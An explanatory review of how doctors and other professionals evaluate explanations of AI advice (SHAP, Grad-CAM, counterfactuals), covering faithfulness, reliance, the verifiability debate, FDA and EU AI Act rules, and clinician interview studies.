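# How professionals evaluate explanations of AI advice in high-stakes decisions

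## Kinds of explanation and the standards for judging them

In many jobs where a wrong decision can do serious harm, professionals now see a computer's recommendation before they decide. Hospital software estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and child-protection software scores reports about families, but a doctor or social worker still makes the final decision. AI advice is the recommendation, diagnosis or risk score they receive. An explanation is anything the system displays with its advice to convey the reasons for it. Most research on how professionals judge explanations comes from medicine. Its findings may not apply to social work, because a doctor can often examine the patient again or order another test, while a social worker weighing a risk to a child often has no such check.

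Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis ImmunoScore, a product of the US company Prenosis, uses up to 22 items in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Two lists below the score show which items raise the patient's risk and which lower it, and the doctor must decide whether to act on this information. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a web copy of the decision summary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in April 2024, includes a sample screen with a score of 92, in the "very high" category. Seven measurements raise the risk, including a breathing rate of 63 a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77 and a temperature of almost 40 °C. Four items lower it: the platelet count, the creatinine level, the patient's age of 56 and a white blood cell count of 11.5.

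Most of the items on the two lists will look familiar to a doctor, but the placement of the white cell count will not. A value of 11.5 is slightly above the range many laboratories treat as normal, and doctors learn to read a raised count as a sign of infection, yet here it is listed among the reasons to worry less. The model could be flawed, the list could be flawed, or the doctor could be unaware of something about sepsis. Each possibility calls for a different response, and the doctor cannot tell from the screen alone which one is right.

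### How systems produce explanations

The two lists on the sepsis screen come from a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input factor a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. SHAP, which ImmunoScore uses, is the most common method. LIME, an older method, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as the explanation. Feature attributions also accompany treatment advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai that recommends insulin doses. A doctor there can click a button to see the ten most important factors behind a dose.

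For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used way of making one. An image network passes the picture through layers of filters, and the last of these layers holds a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis would change if its values rose. It multiplies each grid by this amount and adds the grids together. Then it sets negative totals to zero, so that only support for the diagnosis remains, and stretches the result over the picture.

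The coarseness matters because one highlighted area can contain several features. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a chest X-ray network whose final grids have seven by seven cells, so each cell covers about a fiftieth of the image. A warm patch over the lower left lung could reflect a shadow in the lung, a rib or a tube. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their map highlights the cat in a photograph, but it remains unclear why the network labelled the animal a "tiger cat" in particular.

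A system can also explain its advice by showing similar past cases. It converts every case into a list of numbers, finds the past cases whose numbers are closest to the new one's, and shows them with their confirmed outcomes. The doctor might see five earlier patients, four of whom turned out to have sepsis. This kind of explanation resembles the way clinicians talk to each other, but cases with similar numbers may not be similar in ways that a clinician would care about.

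A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the advice to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. On the sepsis screen, where the "very high" category starts at 87.2, a counterfactual might read, "With a systolic pressure of 105, this patient would be in the high category instead" (the 105 is invented). A program searches for the smallest change that alters the advice by varying the input values and rerunning the model. This doesn't require information about what causes what in the patient's body, because the counterfactual describes only the model.

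Small changes are easy to find but often make little sense, so *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) also requires that the program change few factors and use values that real cases are likely to have. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), a study of heart tracings, distinguishes whether a counterfactual changes the model's diagnosis from whether it makes medical sense, because an altered tracing can change the diagnosis and still look like nothing a cardiologist would recognise. Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactuals for the person affected by a decision, who might be able to earn more before applying again. A doctor, by contrast, cannot make a patient younger and gains more from seeing how close the case is to the model's decision threshold.

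Written rationales give the reasons for AI advice in ordinary sentences. Kayser and colleagues built a system that does this for chest X-rays. A network picks a finding, such as pneumonia, and a text generator then writes a sentence or two based on that finding and the image. The researchers trained the generator on sentences from routine radiology reports, so its output, like those reports, gives the location and size of an abnormality and hedges where a radiologist would. A general-purpose language model needs no such training, since a user can ask it for its reasons.

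All of these are local explanations, which concern one patient, one image or one payment. A global explanation describes how a system behaves across all its cases. The sepsis screen offers both, because a link next to the score, labelled "How does it work and what does it mean?", leads to material on how Prenosis developed and tested the algorithm. Researchers can also build a global ranking of factors from local explanations. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* does this by pooling the absolute SHAP values of many patients. Such a ranking can mislead a reader about a single case. A rare blood abnormality that decides the score for one patient in fifty will correctly sit near the bottom of the global ranking and at the top of that patient's own list.

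### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on a method from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among members who may win more together than they would separately. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on his solution in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the input factors as the team members, and the winnings as the gap between this patient's score and a baseline, which is the model's average output when it has no information about the patient.

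To find a factor's share, one reveals the factors to the model one at a time and notes how far the output moves when the factor in question arrives. The size of the move depends on which factors came before it, so the Shapley value takes the average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\bigr]$$

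Here *F* is the full set of factors, *S* is a group of factors that leaves out factor *i*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in that group. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when it has only the values of the factors in *S*. The square bracket is the change in average output when factor *i* joins the group, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly that group comes before *i*.

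Suppose an invented model uses blood pressure, temperature and age, and the average patient scores 20. For one patient, low blood pressure alone would add 20 points and fever alone would add 10. Both together add 50, because the model gives extra weight to the combination. The patient is 35, which takes off 6 points whatever else the model has to go on. The final score is 20 + 50 − 6 = 64. With three factors there are six orders:

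| Order in which the model receives the factors | Blood pressure | Fever | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, fever, age | +20 | +30 | −6 |
| Blood pressure, age, fever | +20 | +30 | −6 |
| Fever, blood pressure, age | +40 | +10 | −6 |
| Fever, age, blood pressure | +40 | +10 | −6 |
| Age, blood pressure, fever | +20 | +30 | −6 |
| Age, fever, blood pressure | +40 | +10 | −6 |
| **Average (the Shapley value)** | **+30** | **+20** | **−6** |

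The baseline and the three averages add up to the score: 20 + 30 + 20 − 6 = 64. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only this one meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing factor contributes zero, and a factor's contribution does not fall when the model changes to give that factor more effect.

The sum can also hide the joint effects of factors. In the example, twenty of the points come from fever and low pressure together, and the method splits them equally between the two. A doctor who reads "fever +20" can't tell that fever without low pressure would have added only 10. For their insulin system, He and colleagues chose the Shapley Taylor interaction index, a relative of the Shapley value, because it gives combinations of factors their own numbers.

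Calculating SHAP values exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Three factors form eight possible groups, and ImmunoScore's 22 form more than four million, so the software estimates the values by random sampling, in 100 rounds.

Calculating *v*(*S*) raises a harder problem, because most models cannot run with blanks and the program has to fill in the factors it treats as unknown. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, fills them with values from other patients, regardless of the known values. It may then combine this patient's systolic pressure of 77 with someone else's diastolic pressure of 90, which is impossible because diastolic pressure is by definition the lower of the two. Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, but their proposed shortcut for computing it treats the factors as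 independent, and *shapr* (2025) warns that this misleads when factors depend strongly on one another.

Specialists disagree about which version is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) links the choice to the purpose: the interventional version suits debugging a model, and the conditional version suits learning what an observation reveals about the likely prediction. That seems reasonable, but it is awkward for the doctor, because two hospitals could run the same model on the same patient and display different contributions, each correct by its own definition.

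The baseline may explain the puzzling white cell count. Every patient in ImmunoScore's training data had an order for a blood culture, so a doctor already suspected an infection. Among such patients, a count of 11.5 may well be unremarkable. The item would then mean that the count is less worrying than in the typical patient with a suspected infection, not that it protects against sepsis. The FDA summary does not discuss this item, but it cautions that the relation between the factors and the estimate may be complex. In any case, a SHAP value describes the model and, as *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* points out, does not establish that a factor causes sepsis.

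### Four standards

Whether the entry for the white cell count is a good explanation depends on the standard. It does badly on plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person who knows the field. It may still do well on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to keep the two apart. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and who wrongly believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a decision with legal consequences.

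The two standards also need different tests. An expert can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, though experts with different training may disagree. Nobody can judge faithfulness this way because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers instead run experiments on the model. In an erasure test, they delete the words or pixels that the explanation ranks highest, and if the output barely changes, the ranking was wrong.

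Baer, Zhang and colleagues note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) that the results of these tests can depend on how the researcher alters the input, and that different tests can disagree about the same explanation. Measuring faithfulness remains an open problem for language models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and they would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness.

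Factual correctness is whether what an explanation says about the case is true, regardless of what the model used. A written rationale that reports fluid at the base of the left lung is factually correct if the fluid is there, even if that part of the image had no effect on the model's output. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate factual correctness on a seven-point scale. They treat it as independent of the diagnosis, since an explanation can make false statements about the image even when the diagnosis is right, and true ones when it is wrong. He and colleagues divide factual correctness into steps. An item can name a factor that matters for the dose, name it with the right direction of effect, or name it with both the right direction and a suitable size. A doctor who graded the white cell count this way would probably accept it as a factor but reject the stated direction of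 its effect.

The terminology in this field can mislead readers. Baer and colleagues use "correctness" to mean faithfulness, while Kayser and colleagues use it to mean factual truth, so two papers can both report on "explanation correctness" but measure unrelated things.

Finally, usefulness is whether the explanation improves the decision. Kayser and colleagues define it as how well an explanation helps a person tell whether the model's prediction is right. This standard is stricter than whether people like an explanation or feel better informed by it. An explanation can meet it without being faithful at all.

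Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which an explanation is useful but not faithful. A program classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. When its answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words; when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they learn to doubt any answer that comes with highlighted punctuation. A chest X-ray model that worked the same way would accurately describe a shadow in the lung whenever its diagnosis was right and give a garbled rationale whenever it was wrong. The rationales would be useful across all cases, and plausible and factually correct when the diagnosis was right, but they would never be faithful, because the text has no connection with how the model reached the diagnosis. A hospital that wanted better diagnoses might be content with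 these rationales, but they would not help it find out why the model was failing on some group of patients.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude to the system, and reliance is following its advice. The two often go together, but they don't have to. A doctor who thinks little of a sepsis score may still give antibiotics because the hospital's protocol requires them when the score passes a threshold. Another who thinks highly of the score may overrule it for a patient she has known for years. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they need evidence from people's decisions to measure reliance.

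A doctor who agrees with the advice may have reached the same conclusion without it, so agreement alone does not show that the advice influenced the decision. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers often record the professional's opinion before and after it appears.

Over-reliance is following wrong advice. In the sepsis case it would mean treating a patient with a high score but no infection, or sending home a septic patient with a low score. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, as when a doctor dismisses a score of 92 for a patient with sepsis because the white cell count looks odd. Appropriate reliance avoids both. An explanation that only makes doctors more willing to follow the system will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so explanations have to help doctors tell right advice from wrong. The FDA (2024) addresses part of this concern in its order on ImmunoScore,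 which lists over-reliance and misreading of the results among the risks to patients and requires the maker to present the output with the information users need to interpret it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can also take the form of inaction, as when a nurse stops watching for signs of decline because no alarm has sounded. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but a doctor can also over-rely on AI advice after studying the explanation, comparing it with the chart and finding it convincing, if the advice turns out to be wrong. Telling the doctor to pay more attention would not have prevented that mistake.

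Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Kayser and colleagues give it as one reason to measure an explanation's usefulness through decisions rather than users' opinions of it. The sepsis screen is open to this bias because it lists reasons on both sides. A doctor who already suspects sepsis can focus on the breathing rate and temperature, while a colleague who suspects a drug reaction can focus on the platelets and creatinine. Both may become more confident. Unlike automation bias, which draws a decision towards the machine's answer, confirmation bias draws it towards the professional's first opinion, so it can produce under-reliance as easily as over-reliance.

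## The argument that explanations let an expert catch wrong advice

A common reason for showing professionals an explanation is the hope that it will help them catch wrong advice. Suppose a program reports COVID-19 pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and the heat map is brightest over the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. A radiologist knows that the letter has nothing to do with pneumonia, so she disregards the advice and reads the image herself. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes research showing that some real networks built to detect COVID-19 relied on side markers or on the patient's position.

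The argument is that an expert can read the reasons for the advice, compare them with her professional knowledge, and reject the advice if the reasons are bad. Her decisions will improve only if four premises hold. The explanation has to be faithful to how the AI reached its advice, and she has to understand it. Bad reasons have to be a sign of bad advice, and checking the reasons has to take less effort than deciding alone.

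### Where the premises can fail

Abgrall and colleagues warn that explanation methods applied to a finished model only approximate it, and may pick out different features from those the model used. If the network relied on the letter "R" but the heat map highlights the lung, the radiologist sees a sensible reason and accepts advice she should have questioned.

Experts can fail to catch wrong advice even when the explanation is faithful. A doctor may misread the list on the sepsis screen, taking the white cell entry to mean that a raised count protects the patient. Or the doctor may read the list correctly but have nothing to compare it with. The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by the US company Edwards Lifesciences, warns of low blood pressure during surgery. It uses variables selected from millions of candidates in the pressure wave of an artery, and Abgrall and colleagues note that its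 output has no straightforward physiological explanation. An anaesthetist's training provides no basis for judging whether such variables are good reasons for a warning.

Advice can be right even when the explanation gives a bad reason for it. Abgrall and colleagues also describe a model in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that an intensive care patient would die in hospital. The visit does not cause the death, but it often means that the family or the staff expect one, so the prediction may well be right. It would become unreliable if visiting habits changed, and a doctor looking at one patient could not tell from the explanation whether they had.

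In an invented example, a program gives the right answer on 90 of 100 X-rays. Its heat map shows a bad reason for 20 of the answers. The program is right on 14 of those 20 and on 76 of the other 80. A radiologist who rejects the advice whenever the reason is bad throws out 6 wrong answers and 14 right ones. If she then reads 17 of the 20 images correctly on her own, the total rises from 90 to 93. If the images are difficult and she reads only 13 correctly, it falls to 89. Rejecting badly explained advice raises the total only if she is more accurate on those cases than the program, which is right on 70% of them.

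The remaining difficulty is that checking an explanation takes effort. A radiologist who has to study the whole image before she can judge the heat map has already done the work that the advice might have saved. She may still benefit from a second look, but on a busy shift she has little reason to take one.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasons

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld think the argument emphasizes the wrong thing (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). In their view, an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their goal is complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

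The argument's model case is a maze. A program has to determine whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and draws one. Finding the path may have taken a long search, but a person can quickly trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, the person would have to trust the program or solve the maze. NP-complete problems in computer science have the same imbalance, since finding a solution can take impractically long but checking a proposed one is quick. Tracing the line can confirm the program's answer but can't refute it, because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

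When people can check answers, even a poor adviser is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a program that is right on only 10% of images, and two people who are right on 80% and 50% when they work alone. Both can recognise a right answer from its explanation. They accept the program's answer one time in ten and solve the other cases themselves, so their expected accuracy is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

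Most explanations of AI advice do not let a reader verify the answer the way the line through the maze does. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a program labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but a reader who looks only at the highlights will miss that. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Albert Einstein was born. The program answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace, so the reader can confirm the answer. Both examples use highlighting, so the type of explanation does not determine whether it helps.

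Medicine has tasks of both kinds. When a program marks a suspected fracture on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the spot and often decide at once, although an unmarked image does not prove that every bone is intact. A doctor cannot check the sepsis screen's result this way, because she can confirm every item on both lists and still not know whether the patient has sepsis. The lists do help her check the data. A breathing rate of 63 is so high for an adult that she might count the breaths again, and if someone had mistyped the number, she would have good reason to doubt the score. She could catch that error without judging how the model weighs its factors.

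Predictions about what people will do are even harder to check. Whether a defendant reoffends depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so an expert cannot confirm the prediction even with a perfect account of the factors the model used. The same is largely true of a score that predicts harm to a child.

Fok and Weld accept that a very bad reason can be a useful warning, as when a program searching for lung cancer highlights something outside the lung. They expect such warnings to help only rarely, because wrong advice often comes with a credible reason, as in the film review. A bad reason also sometimes accompanies right advice, and an expert may then reject a correct answer. An expert who avoids that mistake still has to work out the case from the beginning, so the explanation saves her no time.

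On this account, faithfulness matters less than the original argument assumes, at least for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct a justification afterwards. The justification misdescribes how they reached the answer, but if it is a sound proof, anyone can use it to check the answer. The complete weights of a large linear model are a faithful explanation, but nobody could use them to check its answers. Fok and Weld allow that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

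To support their view, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the system together outperformed either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three people did as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and reading questions, which differ from professional work in many ways besides verifiability. Only one of the 29 results concerned a medical decision, the treatment of sepsis, and only one concerned fraud.

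Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of over-reliance as following wrong advice. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the system predicts that both will repay, but one of them defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately on one and over-relied on the other, although the officer had no way to tell the two cases apart. Fok and Weld would ask instead whether the system was more likely than the officer to be right. Their standard is fairer to the officer, but applying it requires a good estimate of how accurate the officer and the system each are, which professionals seldom have. The usual definition still works in experiments where the researchers know the right answers, but when outcomes depend partly on chance, no explanation could help a person avoid over-reliance in this sense every time.

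### Testing the model instead of explaining it

A more radical objection is that explanations are the wrong safeguard for individual patients. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to give clinicians the trust, transparency and protection against bias that supporters promise. They would rather rely on validation, which means running the model on patients who were not in its training data, preferably from other hospitals, and comparing its output with their confirmed diagnoses. If a model performs badly on portable X-rays or on older women, a large enough test will reveal the problem even if no one can explain it.

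Part of their case is that explanations can mislead. Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, caution against requiring explanations for models whose workings nobody can follow, because a simpler account produced afterwards sheds little light on how the original model works and gives only "ersatz understanding". Clinicians also prescribe paracetamol and use magnetic resonance scans without fully understanding how either works, as Abgrall and colleagues point out. But drugs reach patients only after trials, and many AI models have not been tested as thoroughly, which is a reason to test them more. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, ask for tests at independent sites and on new patients, separate results for subgroups, studies of how clinicians work with the system, and monitoring after its introduction.

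Ghassemi would still use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a summary of one of her talks. The best-known successes of explanations fit this proposal better than the error-catching argument. Researchers examining the models, not doctors treating patients, discovered the reliance on side markers and priests' visits. An auditor can look at thousands of heat maps, notice that many are bright over the same letter and have the model retrained, while a radiologist who sees one such map with a patient waiting has only a single odd case to go on.

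Defenders of explanations reply that a test measures accuracy across a group, while a clinician has to decide about one person. A program that is right for 95 patients in 100 is wrong for five, and the 95% figure does not identify which five. A confidence score can partly fill this gap, but it gives the clinician nothing to compare with the chart. Validation results also go out of date, as the priest's visits illustrate, and someone at the bedside may notice a change before the next audit. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against critics who question their reliability and their place in guidelines and standards.

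Other replies concern the clinician's role. Abgrall and colleagues, who present both sides, ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they do not fully understand. They compare AI advice to a second opinion from a colleague, whose reasons a doctor would expect to hear. Doctors also need reasons to give patients and families, who cannot meaningfully consent to a treatment justified only by a computer's recommendation. On the other side, they note that human experts often cannot fully explain their decisions either. An intensive care specialist may decide whom to admit partly through intuition or bias, and nobody insists on a complete explanation.

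The replies show that clinicians need reasons, but not that current explanations supply accurate ones. A doctor who repeats an explanation that misstates how a model reached its advice does not leave a family better informed. A hospital can both test a model and explain its output, so much of the dispute is about which to prioritize. The disagreement grows when a law accepts one safeguard in place of the other.

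### US law: reviewing the basis for a recommendation

In the United States, the FDA regulates much of the software that helps doctors to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of it, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA accordingly divides decision-support software into "device" and "non-device" products. To qualify for the exemption, a program has to meet four criteria:

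1. It does not process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or a practice guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations for it.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

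The last criterion is a legal version of the error-catching argument. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out what a review of the basis requires. The agency issued this non-binding guidance on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The FDA recommends that makers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected patient data. None of these recommendations calls for a heat map or a feature attribution.

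One of the FDA's examples comes close to what Fok and Weld want. In it, a program lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease, names the practice guidelines it follows and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. A doctor can open those guidelines and check the match.

The FDA's exemption from regulation excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review its advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke might be exempt, but one that predicts either within the next 24 hours would not be. Software that analyses X-rays can never qualify, regardless of the quality of its heat maps.

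The error-catching argument matters a great deal for the programs that do qualify, because they can be sold without an FDA review of their accuracy, on the assumption that professionals will judge each recommendation for themselves. The criterion concerns what the maker intends. The FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but it does not ask for proof that doctors catch more errors. The objection by Ghassemi and colleagues is strongest for these programs, because the opportunity to review a recommendation replaces a regulator's check on performance. The FDA does ask makers to describe their own validation studies, so the objection is weaker for doctors who read those descriptions.

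### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers more professions. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Article 13, in the European Commission's online text, requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A maker could therefore comply without explaining individual recommendations if the organisation could interpret them another way.

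Article 14 depends more directly on an expert who catches errors. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. These duties fall largely on the maker. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on the maker does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. In a hospital, for example, a warning about over-reliance will do little for a doctor who has one minute for each alert.

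Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under EU product-safety laws. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices belong to the later group. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the act only if their design changes significantly, but makers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A child-protection office could therefore use an older risk score for several more years before these duties took effect.

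Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, such as a benefit claimant, and not to the professional who makes it. The claimant can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right depends less on the argument that explanations help experts catch errors, because it is valuable for letting people understand a decision and perhaps dispute it. Claimants know their own income and family circumstances, so they may even catch an error that the caseworker could not.

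The right covers most of the uses in Annex III but not systems that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices, so many patients will not have it. AlgoSoc, a research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one. It is also unclear when the right takes effect. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and the remaining provisions it did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing. But it did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

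## Interviews and surveys: what professionals say makes an explanation good

The argument that explanations help experts catch errors depends on experts reading the explanation for each piece of advice. Many professionals say they would do so only some of the time. One clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open the explanation if the program's estimate of a patient's risk differed from their own, but probably not if the two agreed. This saves time, but nobody then checks the cases where the clinician and the program make the same mistake.

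In 2019, Tonekaboni and colleagues surveyed intensive care and emergency medicine staff for *What Clinicians Want*. The staff valued explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. The same year, Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists about a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. According to *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), the pathologists wanted to know how cautious the tool was in general and what data its makers had trained it on, information that an explanation of one patient's result cannot provide. Many later studies are interviews with 16 people or fewer. Such interviews are good at bringing out people's reasons, but a count such as "12 of 14" is weak evidence about a whole profession.

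### Agreement with their own reasoning

Heart failure can worsen suddenly, which doctors call decompensation. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that predicts decompensation from seven blood measurements. All 15 looked at the same patient, the same predicted risk and three explanations of that risk. One was a SHAP bar chart. Another was a table of three counterfactuals, which are sets of blood values that would have changed the prediction. The third came from Anchors, which looks for a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the model's output.

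Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked Anchors last. Ten said the SHAP chart matched their clinical reasoning. One cardiologist would have guessed that the most important factor was NT-proBNP, a substance that rises in the blood when the heart is under strain, and the chart showed the same.

Professionals did not always like an explanation that agreed with their reasoning. Ten interviewees thought the Anchors rule, which used only two measurements, was too simple or too obvious to add much. "I already knew that," said the internist. These professionals wanted an explanation to fit their reasoning but also tell them something new. The two wishes can conflict, because the most informative item on a list may be the one that looks wrong.

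Psychologists at a Danish online clinic also valued explanations that resembled their own reasoning. The clinic treats depression, panic disorder and phobias, and its program uses a patient's questionnaires to estimate which treatment fits best. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) had the psychologists try the program on made-up patient records and comment as they went. The psychologists liked seeing the factors for and against each prediction, which is how they weigh evidence themselves, and they liked scores that resembled the questionnaire totals they already used. They were willing to rely on the program for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, if it had safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk.

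Kelly and colleagues distinguish trust based on a system's reasoning from trust based on tests of its performance. When professionals find that a system's reasoning matches their own, this supports only the first kind of trust. They are judging whether the reasoning is plausible, and they would readily accept a model that had learned their own misconceptions. The psychologists seem to have recognised that familiar reasoning was not enough, because they also asked for continuing evaluation data.

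### When two explanations name different factors

Different explanation methods, applied to the same model and patient, can highlight different factors. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, and it makes it harder to judge an explanation by how well it fits one's own reasoning. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, studied how clinicians react to it. Between February and July 2024 they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, half of whom had more than 20 years' experience. Eleven had used decision-support software, none of it AI-driven, and the other three still worked with paper charts.

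The interviews included two scenarios built from real hospital records. In each, a prototype correctly warned that a patient was likely to deteriorate enough to set off the hospital's early-warning system. The prototype can predict this up to eight hours ahead. Next to the warning were two lists of the three most important factors, each produced by a different method. For the first patient, one list ranked the vital sign that set off the alarm first, while the other left it out. For the second patient, both lists included the vital sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

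The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much. One senior doctor pointed out that clinicians often reach the same conclusion from different evidence. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because she or her colleagues would have to find out what was wrong with the patient anyway. Twelve of the 14 described explanations as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed with everything else they knew. Six said they cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations.

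They still cared about the content. Twelve said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust. The senior doctor who accepted the disagreement also said that information out of context could be enough to make a clinician less certain. Rahman and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tolerate some disagreement between methods if the prediction is accurate and the explanations make clinical sense.

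Whether this tolerance is wise depends partly on why the methods disagree. Often they calculate different things. Suppose an invented model gives a patient 80 points for low oxygen, for fast breathing or for both, and 20 points for neither. A patient with both signs scores 80. Four methods, each comparing this patient with one who has neither sign, would give these results:

| Method | What it calculates | Result for this patient |
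|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each sign's average contribution over both possible orders | 30 points each |
| Deleting one factor at a time | The fall in the score when one sign is absent | 0 points each |
| Anchors | A short rule that is enough for the score | Low oxygen alone, or fast breathing alone |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that lowers the score | Both signs must return to normal |

Every result in the table correctly describes the model. But a doctor who saw only the Anchors rule might conclude that breathing did not matter, and one who saw only the deletion result might conclude that neither sign mattered.

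Rankings can differ for equally harmless reasons. Suppose another model adds one point for each heartbeat per minute above average and three points for each breath per minute above average. A patient with a heart rate 40 above average and a breathing rate 4 above average gets 40 points from heart rate and 12 from breathing rate, so SHAP lists heart rate first. A method that reports the effect of one extra beat or breath lists breathing rate first.

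Other disagreements come from the approximations in SHAP and LIME, or from different ways of filling in unknown factors. Breathing rate and oxygen level often change together, so a small difference in method can move credit from one to the other. A clinician comparing two lists cannot tell whether they reflect different definitions or a mistake in one of them.

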